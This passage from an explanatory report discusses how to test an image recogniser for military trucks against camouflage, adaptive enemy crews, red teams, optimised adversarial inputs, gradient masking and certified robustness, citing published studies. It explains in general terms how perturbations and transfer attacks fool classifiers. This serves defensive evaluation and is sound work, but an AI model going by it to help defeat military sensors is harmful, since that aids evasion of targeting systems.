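A defender who moves second can therefore train on the enemy's own methods, and random trials estimate a definite miss rate again. Let $Q$ be the probabilities with which the enemy picks each alteration $g$. The miss rate is then

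$$M_{\text{improvised}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\left[\ell(g(x))\right]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, as before. The zero-failure test works for altered trucks as long as $Q$ and the mix of encounters $x$ stay the same.

A defence against a known method of attack can be worth having even if it fails against other methods. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter built to cope with deliberately misspelled words. It could still make mistakes on other messages, but spammers often used misspellings at the time.

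Even if $Q$ is fixed, the average may be a poor forecast. Suppose enemy crews have 20 kinds of covering. Nineteen leave the invented recogniser's miss rate at 7.35%, and one raises it to 60%. If each crew picks a covering at random, the average miss rate is 10%, which is a fair forecast for the next hundred trucks. If instead a headquarters picks one covering at random and uses it on every truck in the army, the average over its possible choices is still 10%, but the actual miss rate will be either 7.35% or 60%. The average would be a fair forecast only over many independent decisions by headquarters, which may make only one in a war.

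### Unknown coverings and crews who learn

An obvious objection to the argument is that nobody can sample the enemy's procedure before a war. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which adapt to attacks already under way, from proactive ones, which have to anticipate them. Their argument favours the defender only in the reactive case, but an acceptance test usually takes place before the enemy has covered any trucks.

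Sampling is difficult even after the fighting starts. Trucks that escape both the recogniser and the human analysts never enter the collection of photographs, so it will contain too many of the coverings that are easy to see through. Testers can reduce this bias by using captured vehicles or pictures taken by people on the ground, who did not need the recogniser to find the truck.

A second objection is that crews notice what works. Once an enemy sees results and tries again, his choices begin to depend on the classifier, even though he has never had a copy of it. Suppose the crews with 20 coverings start by choosing at random, and after each round of journeys every crew copies the covering of a randomly chosen surviving truck. The table shows the miss rate if the defender destroys every truck he recognises and if he destroys only half of them, assuming nothing else destroys trucks.

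| Round | Miss rate if all recognised trucks are lost | Miss rate if half of them are lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 23% | 11% |
| Third | 48% | 13% |
| Fourth | 58% | 15% |

By the fourth round in the first case, 97% of crews use the effective covering, without needing to know why it works. With a different recogniser, different trucks would have survived and the crews would have copied something else. $Q$ therefore now depends on the model, and a test on first-round trucks no longer predicts the miss rate. In the second case many trucks survive by luck, so the survivors' coverings are a less reliable guide and the crews learn more slowly.

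The argument therefore holds as long as the enemy does not change his choices in response to his results. Testers can check for this by counting the coverings each week. If the mix keeps moving towards those the recogniser misses, they should stop relying on the old average. Even then, the miss rate in this example cannot exceed 60%, the rate for the worst covering on the list.

### What eight undetected Marines prove

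If the eight Marines had been random draws from some population of people approaching the robot, the zero-failure formula would apply in reverse. Let $p$ be the probability that the system detects such a person. Eight independent people all escape with probability $(1-p)^8$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} = 0.312$$

The result would then put the detection rate below about 31%, at 95% confidence.

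But the eight results were not independent. Two people under one box made a single attempt, and the two who somersaulted used the same method. Counting each pair once leaves six attempts and raises the limit to 39%. All eight people had also spent six days together before facing the same challenge, and could share ideas. If every approach came from one idea, such as "don't look like a person walking", and all would have succeeded or failed together, there was effectively one trial, and the limit rises to 95%, which provides almost no information.

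The Marines' attempts were also a poor sample, because the Marines chose approaches they hoped the system would miss. Even a valid 31% would describe only people with the same preparation trying to evade the system in the same exercise, not an enemy patrol that has never heard of the robot and walks up the road.

The result still disproves the general claim that the system detects people who approach it. That claim covered inventive people like the Marines, and one counterexample is enough to disprove it, however the testers found it. The episode also shows that evading the system required no more than one day, a box and a tree, even for people with no copy of the model.

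A claim with a percentage in it is harder to disprove. If a system detects 90% of people whatever they do, each attempt still has a one in ten chance of going undetected. The probability that all eight attempts go undetected is one in a hundred million if they are independent, but one in ten if they succeed or fail together. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the somersaults, because covering 300 metres that way takes minutes and the system had to keep missing two people the whole time they were in view. To estimate the detection rate for somersaulting, testers would have to ask other people to somersault towards the robot on other days. If the system missed 29 of them in a row, that rate would be below 10%, at 95% confidence.

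### Trials over a declared library

Testers who can't sample the enemy's procedure can list countermeasures and test each one. Moore mentions tarpaulins and changes of vehicle as well as tyres. The list should also include crude methods. Gilmer and colleagues point out that somebody who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which is much easier than designing a subtle pattern.

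Each entry needs a written description, and several crews should apply the covering, because Russian ground crews laid the tyres in various patterns. Twenty-nine photographs of one pattern would test only that pattern. Testers then draw encounters at random for each covering and mix in uncovered trucks as a control. If the recogniser also misses the uncovered trucks that day, the sensor or the weather may be the cause.

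Requiring a minimum reliability for every covering protects users against any mix of coverings, for the same reason as with weather and terrain. If no failures are allowed, testing 20 coverings takes 29 trials each, or 580 in total, but a recogniser that is 99% reliable under every covering would pass only 0.3% of the time. Allowing up to two failures in 61 trials for each covering raises the total to 1,220 trials and that recogniser's chance of passing to 62%.

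Developers who see the library will train on it, so testers should keep part of it secret. Suppose they pick ten coverings at random, withhold them, and find that the recogniser meets its minimum on all ten. If the ten are independent draws from the coverings these testers might have thought of, the result supports the claim that the recogniser would meet its minimum on at least 74% of such coverings, though the enemy may think of different ones.

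If a fraction $u$ of the enemy's trucks have coverings that are not in the library, and the miss rate is at most $m$ for every covering that is, the overall miss rate is at most $(1-u)m + u$. With $m$ at 20% and $u$ at 10%, that is 28%. Testers cannot know $u$ in advance, but users can count unfamiliar coverings once the fighting starts.

### Red teams with stated limits

A red team can find methods that nobody thought to put in the library. Its result is hard to interpret unless the testers state how much time the team had, what materials it could use and what feedback it received. For the invented recogniser, they might give five soldiers two days and a yard full of netting, tyres, scrap metal and branches, and tell them after each pass only whether the recogniser had found the truck. That feedback would let the team learn faster than most real crews could, because a real crew may lose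 its truck when a guess fails. A team with no feedback would represent an enemy at the start of a war, and one that received the recogniser's numerical scores would be closer to an optimising adversary.

Testers also need to record the team's failures. The recogniser misses 7.35% of ordinary trucks, so a team that tries 40 useless coverings once each has a 95% chance of seeing at least one appear to work. Testers should retest any covering that seems to work in new random trials with other crews, and count only those trials towards its miss rate.

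A red team's failure to fool the classifier is weak evidence that other teams would fail, because each team counts as one sample, however many soldiers it has or passes it makes. Soldiers in a team share ideas, as the Marines did, and a hundred failed passes may all follow from one bad guess about the classifier. If three teams work separately and all fail, the zero-failure formula supports only the claim that at least 37% of similar teams would fail under the same limits. Raising that figure to 90% would take 29 teams, all failing.

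Comparing teams that receive different amounts of feedback can expose a poor test. A team with more feedback could ignore the extra and do whatever the other team did, so it should be at least as successful. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears to hold up better against a strictly more powerful attacker, and treat it as a sign of incomplete evaluation. With only a few teams, such a result may also be luck, and more teams or more time would help to distinguish the two.

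### Claims and how long they last

Suppose testers run 167 trials with each of the 20 coverings, and the recogniser misses the truck in 100 of the trials with the worst one. The manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that, in the tested mix of conditions, this version misses at most 66% of trucks wearing the listed coverings, however the enemy divides his trucks among them. The claim still holds if crews copy one another, but not if they invent a twenty-first covering or use two at once. If the enemy can also choose the weather or terrain, testers need separate trials for each covering in each condition.

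Testers can make a much stronger claim about one covering already in use. If the recogniser missed 12 of 167 randomly drawn trucks with a particular stripe pattern, it misses at most about 11% of such trucks, at 95% confidence, though this figure is useful only until the crews repaint.

A red-team result shows only what particular people achieved under particular limits. If three teams find no reliable method of evasion in two days, that gives little information about an enemy with two months or a new material. A successful evasion is also evidence only about the version that the team defeated, so testers have to repeat the library trials and bring back the red teams after retraining.

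The enemy can often change his method faster than this. Moore described a defender who spends six months adapting to tyres, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen of CSIS cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week. If an enemy changes his covering every four weeks, a defender who needs one week to collect images, retrain and test has a current model for three weeks in four, but a defender who needs six months never has one.

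Central Command responded by planning to let users label new images and retrain models themselves. In a trial planned for October 2024, five user groups would grade five vendors' tools, mainly on ease of use. Retraining by users shortens the delay, but each retraining creates a version that nobody has tested. Users can run a small test of each new version on images they kept out of training. A unit with 100 independent pictures of trucks under a new covering could train on 71 of them and hold back 29 chosen at random. If the new version recognises all 29, the unit can claim, with 95% confidence, a reliability of at least 0.90 against that covering. The claim holds until the enemy changes the covering or somebody retrains the model again.

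## Inputs optimised against a particular classifier

The crews who copied the coverings of surviving trucks learned about the recogniser one journey at a time. An adversary with a copy of the classifier, or a good substitute, can use a computer to optimise an image against it, altering the image, checking how the score responds and altering it again thousands of times an hour. This search can find changes that random trials would almost never include, and most of the tests described so far rely on random trials.

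### Why random trials miss what a search finds

The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b$$

Suppose the invented recogniser gives each image a linear score $s(x)$ and reports a truck if the score is above zero. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, so $d$ is 10,000, and each pixel has a weight of 1 or −1. Someone changes every pixel by two grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. If every change lowers the score, the score falls by 20,000. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 200.

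The ratio is much the same when the weights are unequal. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and let $\|w\|$ be the size of the weights, measured the same way. A change aligned with the weights moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, the most a change of that size can move it. A change in a random direction moves it by about $\varepsilon\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ pixels, the aligned change has about 100 times the effect.

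Suppose a fall of 10,000 in the score, half of the aligned effect, is enough to change the label from "truck" to "nothing of interest". A search then needs to change each pixel by only one grey level, which a human viewer would be very unlikely to notice. A random change of two grey levels per pixel works only if at least 7,500 of the 10,000 pixel changes lower the score, which has a probability below $10^{-500}$. A billion such random trials would almost certainly fail to flip the label. Random noise would need to be about 43 grey levels per pixel to flip it in 1% of trials.

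Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) that the gap grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers. They also measured it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 4s from 5s and was right on 93% of test images. With every image scaled to a size of 1, a search could flip the label with an average change of 0.08, while random noise could reach 0.97 before it flipped more than 1% of labels. The ratio is about 12, matching the calculation above for images of 784 pixels. A more flexible classifier, right on 99.4% of test images, withstood larger changes of both kinds, 0.24 and 2.51, but the ratio was still about 10.

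The same paper describes a classifier that makes no errors on its test images but is easy to fool. Each image contains a vertical or horizontal line, and every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical images than in the horizontal. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by total brightness without responding to the line's direction, so a tiny change in brightness flips its answer. In the paper's four-pixel version, a change of 0.1 is enough, while a classifier that responds to the line's direction withstands any change smaller than 0.71. Both classify every unaltered image correctly, so testing them on more unaltered images could not distinguish them.

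### Enemies who control only part of the image

A real enemy cannot adjust every pixel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who can change the input only by adding $m$ random patterns, each at any strength. This attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest one that would work if he controlled every pixel. The table applies this result to the linear recogniser.

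| What the search can vary | Change needed, relative to the smallest that works | Grey levels per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One random pattern, at any strength | About 100 times, with wide variation | About 100 |
| 100 random patterns, in any combination | 10 times | 10 |
| Every pixel | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore gets most of the benefit of searching. The formula also holds for neural networks if the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the image. The 2016 paper tested four networks on 1,000 images each, and the average change needed was within about 10% of the prediction, even when the search was limited to 1% of the dimensions.

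Paint is not a random pattern, so the formula is only a rough guide to what a painter could do. For the linear recogniser, we can calculate the effect of paint directly. If the truck fills 600 of the 10,000 pixels and the enemy can change only those, he has to alter each by about 17 grey levels to lower the score by 10,000. That is a mild change of shade, but he has to know which pixels to darken and which to lighten. If he chose at random for each pixel, changes of that size would lower the score by 10,000 only if all 600 choices were right.

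### What a clean random test leaves open

If the recogniser passes 299 random encounters without a miss, the claim of 99% reliability is sound, but it covers only the average case. Two recognisers that do equally well on ordinary images are equally likely to pass this test, even if an aligned change of one grey level can defeat one of them and the other withstands a change of 50.

Adding random noise to the test images does not show whether a classifier can resist crafted inputs. If 10,000 random changes to one image do not change its label, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such changes would. The true share could be as small as $10^{-500}$, but the enemy needs only one change that works and has a method for finding it.

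Gilmer and colleagues mention an extreme case from earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset. An attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate was below $10^{-8}$, which a zero-failure test would need about 300 million trials to establish. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about what such results imply. They argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space. He replied that the volume of errors usually matters less than how easy they are to find and repeat. One simple attack produces a set of inputs with zero volume, so random sampling would never land in it, but for most undefended models the set contains an error with very high probability. The linear example supports Goodfellow, because the aligned changes are a negligible share of all possible changes, yet a search finds them directly.

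### Using attacks as tests

Random trials cannot find these failures, so testers have to search for them as an enemy would. In a neural network, the most damaging direction in which to change an image differs from one image to the next, but developers can calculate it from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change with each pixel. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that worsens the classifier's score most, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the permitted limit. Testers then report "robust accuracy", the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

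A successful attack is conclusive about that image. If a change of size 0.3 flips the label, the smallest change that does so is at most 0.3. A failed attack has no such force, because a better search might have succeeded. The test therefore limits robustness from one side only. If $M_{\text{attack}}$ is the miss rate that a particular attack causes within a perturbation set, and $M_{\text{crafted}}$ is the rate that the best permitted changes would cause, then

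$$M_{\text{attack}} \le M_{\text{crafted}}$$

Suppose testers attack the invented recogniser in 1,000 random encounters and it misses 90 vehicles, compared with about 74 without the attack. The usual statistics would give an upper limit of about 11% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. That limit accounts for chance in which encounters were sampled, but not for the possibility that a stronger attack would cause more misses. The true miss rate on crafted inputs could be 11% or 100%, and running the same attack on a million encounters would not show which.

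Testers can at least check that their search works. If they remove the limit on the size of the change, the attack could replace the truck with an empty field, so it should succeed on every image, and if it fails on any, it is broken. They can also increase the number of steps. If the number of classifier misses is still rising when they stop, a longer search would probably find more.

### Defences that looked strong

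Researchers have often overestimated their defences because they tested them against weak attacks. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three later papers found to be less robust than their inventors had reported. By 2025 the count had passed 50, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The researchers who found these weaknesses had designed their attacks for the particular defence they were testing.

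A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without making the classifier harder to fool. For example, if a recogniser rounds its score to the nearest whole number, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the score the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Changes that would fool the recogniser still exist, and an attacker can find them by using an unrounded copy of the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, found that seven of the nine defences it examined from one leading conference relied on effects of this kind, which attackers could get around.

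Hardness inversion, in which a more powerful attacker does worse, can reveal that a test attack is too weak. Suppose an attacker with full access to the recogniser causes a miss rate of 12%, while one with only a substitute model causes 30%. The first attacker could have used the second's images, so 12% understates what the first can do. The testers should report a miss rate of at least 30% and repair the first attack. Another sign of a weak attack is that attempts to produce one chosen wrong label succeed more often than attempts to produce any wrong label.

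The absence of warning signs does not prove that a defence works. Researchers had begun to treat a list of five symptoms of masked gradients as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that checking for these symptoms does not catch every case (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

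Testing has since become more standardised. AutoAttack combines several attacks that need no tuning by the user, and according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) it is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that results are still sensitive to an attack's settings, and that AutoAttack's stricter tests sharply lowered the scores of many models that had seemed reliable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that researchers often use flawed methods to compare attacks, and presents AttackBench, a common procedure for finding the implementations that come closest to a model's worst case.

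Even a good standard suite of attacks is only a minimum, because newer attacks can be stronger. In May 2026, *SDM* (2026) claimed higher success rates than any earlier attack of its type, with a similar amount of computation. A recogniser that resisted the best attack available in April may have done worse in a June test without any change to the model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, found evidence against the assumption that a model is safe if it passes a fixed set of attacks. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) partly blames poor evaluation for slow progress even on small changes to images, which it calls a "toy" problem.

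Most of the broken defences were published, so outsiders could attack them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* warns that fewer outsiders may check defences for large language models, because the work costs so much more. A secret military recogniser would also get little outside checking, so its buyer would have to pay for independent attackers with full access to the model and an incentive to break it.

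### Certificates

A certificate proves that no change inside a stated perturbation set alters the classifier's answer, which avoids the contest between attackers and defenders. Exact methods determine whether such a change exists, but as of 2019 they worked only on moderately sized networks. Conservative methods either prove that no such change exists or give no result, and the lack of a result does not show that the classifier is weak on that input.

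Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with a network of any size. It turns an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one, which takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add separate random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on every copy.
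3. Return the label that it gives most often.

Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the probability of any other label. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

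The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. With two labels, this turns out to be a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers the winning share from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With the figures above, a change of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and only a change of 1.16 can bring it down to 50% and threaten the result.

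This is the earlier linear calculation in reverse. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 10,000 pixels has a total size of about 50, which is 43 times the certified radius. The same ratio applied to the linear recogniser, where random noise had to be 43 times as large as the aligned change before it flipped 1% of labels. Random trials can therefore provide some information about the worst case, but only for changes far smaller than the noise.

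The vote is a random sample, so the certificate needs a confidence level. If 299 noisy copies are all labelled "truck", the zero-failure formula supports a $p_A$ of 0.99 at 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

They applied the method to 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 kinds of object.

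| Noise level $\sigma$ | Right without any attack | Certified radius | Right and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The figures come from a 2019 network, so they are a poor guide to current accuracy, but they show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the guarantee. More noise permits a larger radius but makes objects harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise. Even so, a distant truck that fills only a few pixels may disappear in it.

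Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, which is acceptable in a laboratory but too slow for most drones. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of photographs because the result was too close. An attacker can force it to abstain by making votes close on purpose, even inside the certified radius. If the classifier reports nothing when it abstains, the truck goes unrecognised despite the certificate. To avoid this, the system would have to pass such images to an analyst.

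### Why a tarpaulin lies outside the certificate

A radius of 1.16 is small in physical terms. In an image of 10,000 pixels, it allows a change of about three grey levels in every pixel. It covers any change to a single pixel, but not a change of two pixels from black to white, which has a size of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Suppose a tarpaulin changes the truck's 600 pixels by 60 grey levels each. The size of that change is $\sqrt{600}$ × 60/255, or about 5.8, five times the certificate's radius. The certificate would cover the tarpaulin only if it changed each pixel by about 12 grey levels or less. The certificate also wouldn't cover a new viewpoint, because the edges of the truck and its shadow all move. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a human viewer but is a large change by any measure of this type.

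The recogniser may still be right when an image changes by more than the radius, but the votes cannot guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues show that for any such change, some classifier would have produced the same votes but given a different answer to the changed image. Testers could certify more only by using further facts about the model or a different kind of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that certify regions of other shapes, including some that allow more change in one direction than in another. To certify a recogniser against tarpaulins, however, somebody would first have to describe mathematically everything a tarpaulin can do to an image.

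A certificate also guarantees only that the recogniser's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the recogniser labels a truck as a barn, the certificate may prove that it will keep doing so. To support a claim about reliability, testers have to certify images with known labels from a random sample of encounters. Like any other sample, it can stop being representative when the conditions of use change.

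### Whether an enemy would bother

One argument that this grade of attack hardly matters is that somebody who wants to fool a driverless car can knock over a stop sign. That works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle pattern on the sign may not work on the car's actual software. Gilmer and colleagues add that signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

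The argument applies fairly well to trucks. Netting is cheap, needs no programmers and can deceive a human analyst as well as a machine, whereas an optimised pattern may fool only the machine. Testers with a limited budget should therefore try tarpaulins, darkness and fog before they pay for an elaborate search for optimised patterns. But in some situations such a search would be worth the effort to an enemy.

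One use for an optimised pattern is defending a fixed target. The owner of a bridge or a radar station cannot move it or choose the weather in which it is seen, and covering it may stop it from working. But the owner can predict the directions from which sensors will view it and work for months on a single pattern. The pattern matters only if the attacker still needs a classifier. A weapon that flies to known coordinates does not need one, but a weapon that compares its camera image with a stored picture before striking might be vulnerable.

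Searching for an input that fools a classifier is also more worthwhile when many drones use the same model. Every copy of a trained classifier makes the same mistakes, so an input found by one search works against every drone that runs that version. If the search costs as much as 500 tarpaulins, it is far too expensive for one truck, but spread over 10,000 trucks it adds a twentieth of the price of a tarpaulin to each.

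The enemy may not need a copy of the classifier either, because images that fool one model often fool others. Goodfellow describes an experiment in which researchers optimised images against four of five well-known image networks and tested the images on the fifth. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of them correctly, depending on which network it was. Transfer is less certain against a military classifier whose training data is secret. The researchers also altered digital images, by about 17 grey levels per pixel, which is easier than painting a truck to fool a sensor from many angles. An attacker who can observe the classifier's outputs can train a substitute model to imitate it, which Goodfellow says improves the rate of transfer.

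None of this shows that any army has fielded an optimised pattern. Defences can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so how much to spend on them depends partly on how often the buyer expects to meet such a pattern. Goodfellow compares an undefended ImageNet model with a defended one that did worse on unaltered photographs and better on attacked ones. The defended model was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. That threshold assumes that the test attack was as good as the enemy's and that enemies do not attack vulnerable models more often.

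### The two claims that remain

An attack-based test supports a claim of the form "no failure found by these methods within this budget". For the invented recogniser, it might read: "We drew 1,000 encounters at random from the tested mix. Two specialists with full access to this version had four weeks, 5,000 hours of processor time and a standard suite of attacks. In 910 encounters, they found no change of size 1.16 or less that caused a miss." Each detail affects how strong the evidence is. If the specialists had spent an afternoon with a single attack, the 910 would be very weak evidence.

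A certificate supports the claim that no input within a given set fools the classifier. Suppose the testers build a smoothed version of the classifier, run it on the same encounters, and certify a correct answer at a radius of 1.16 in 520 of them. They can then claim with 95% confidence that, in at least 49% of encounters from this population, no change of size 1.16 or less makes the smoothed version miss the vehicle, provided that an analyst checks every image on which it abstains.

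The 91% is an upper limit on the first recogniser's robust accuracy on those encounters, and the 49% is a lower limit on the smoothed version's, so the two figures don't show a buyer which is better. The testers can make the comparison fairer by attacking the smoothed version too. If it still recognises the vehicle in 700 of the 1,000 encounters, its true robust accuracy on them is between 52% and 70%. A better attack could later lower the 70%, but the 52% will hold unless someone retrains the model.

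## Whether robustness to one kind of input carries over to another

Testing a recogniser against weather, coverings and optimised attacks takes three separate sets of trials, and the attacks also need specialists and weeks of computing. Manufacturers would save a great deal if a good result against one kind of input were evidence about the others. Experiments on this have had mixed results, and most of them used ordinary photographs.

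A guarantee for every change in a set also covers changes chosen from that set at random, so this kind of carry-over needs no experiment. The smoothed recogniser was certified in at least 49% of encounters against any change of size 1.16 or less. Random sensor noise of two grey levels per pixel has a total size of about 0.8 in an image of 10,000 pixels, so the same version must also be right in at least 49% of encounters with that noise. This inference is valid but rarely useful, because a direct test on noisy images would probably support a much higher figure. The certificate does not cover snow, a steeper camera angle or tarpaulins, because those changes lie outside the set.

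### Errors in noise and errors under attack

For a linear classifier, the error rate in random noise determines exactly how far away the nearest adversarial error is. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the distance is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether neural networks behave the same way. For each image they found the noise level at which a network was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy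 copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But when the search allowed any wrong label, it found an error only 0.024 away, so the noise errors for one label can be a poor guide to the nearest error of any kind.

They also used a theorem showing that for any classifier, linear or not, at least half of the noisy images must lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A high error rate in noise is therefore strong evidence of weakness to attack, at least for images that already contain noise. A low rate is much less informative. To keep errors more than 5.0 away from most images with noise of 0.6, a classifier needs an error rate below $10^{-15}$, and showing that would take about three million billion trials without a failure.

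The link gives testers a simple check on a claimed defence, which is to measure its accuracy in random noise. Ford and colleagues tried several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. A manufacturer whose "hardened" recogniser does no better in noise than the old one should explain why. The check can also raise a false alarm. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits withstood small changes to every pixel, but when random pixels turned black it was right on only 27.5% of images, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. The trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

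### Training that helps in noise and hurts in fog

In adversarial training, developers harden a network by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the right labels for the attacked images. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one hardened this way and another trained on images with mild random noise. They tested all three on photographs with simulated damage at five levels of severity.

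| Simulated damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Blur, as through rough glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog, most severe level | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

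The averages suggest that hardening carries over to natural damage, but the individual rows show large gains in noise and blur and a large loss in fog. An army that replaced the ordinary network with the hardened one would make attacks with small pixel changes harder, but an enemy who waited for thick fog would see the error rate rise from 23% to 56%. The averages also give every type of damage equal weight, although the types never occur equally often in real conditions.

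Even the file format can affect accuracy. A network trained with noise correctly classified 57% of ImageNet photographs under the most severe noise, but only 10% when the testers used compressed copies, although people can hardly see the difference. Testers who run a recogniser on stored drone footage should therefore check whether compression has changed the result.

A single training setting can also move the two kinds of robustness in opposite directions. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) adjusted how strongly each unit in a network specialises in one class of object. Reducing specialisation raised average accuracy on damaged photographs from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of damage, but made the network easier to attack. Increasing it made the network harder to attack but left accuracy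 on damaged images unchanged or lower. A developer who tuned this setting using only one of the two tests would probably weaken the recogniser on the other.

### Predicting the effect of natural shift

Simulated fog is still an edit to an existing photograph. Accuracy on familiar images has predicted accuracy under natural shift better than accuracy in noise or under attack has. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on images like its training data with its accuracy on images from elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 162 models to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, using the region of the world where each model did worst. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%, the models' accuracies on familiar and later images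 fell almost on a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit).

Such a line helps a buyer choose between models, but the old accuracy figure still does not apply to new conditions. The models usually do worse on the new images, and testers have to collect some of those images to measure the drop.

The line also fails for some kinds of change. Miller and colleagues found that models which detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue images from familiar hospitals scored between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. Radar may be closer to this case than to the satellite images, since the classifier with the best standard score in ATRNet-STAR was far from the best on new terrain.

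In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether resistance to noise or attacks predicts performance under natural shift. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. A generally better model tends to score higher on every test, so comparing raw accuracies would have been misleading. They therefore fitted a line relating accuracy on the familiar test to accuracy on the new one for 78 ordinary models, and called each other model's distance above that line its "effective robustness". For example, if ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the familiar test usually reach 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the first and 75% on the second has an effective robustness of five percentage points.

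The new test was ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet's. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness against simulated damage, and −0.05 with effective robustness against attacks. Taori and colleagues do not discuss it, but these correlations are low partly because there was little variation for any test to predict. Among the more accurate models, even the best lay only about two points above the line on ImageNetV2.

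Robustness carried over better when the natural change resembled the small changes used in training. The researchers took short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models lay 6.7 points above the line on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training also lowered their ordinary accuracy. Among models of one common design, the adversarially trained versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames of the first collection than the ordinary version, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary one. Results were more favourable on paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects, where one adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

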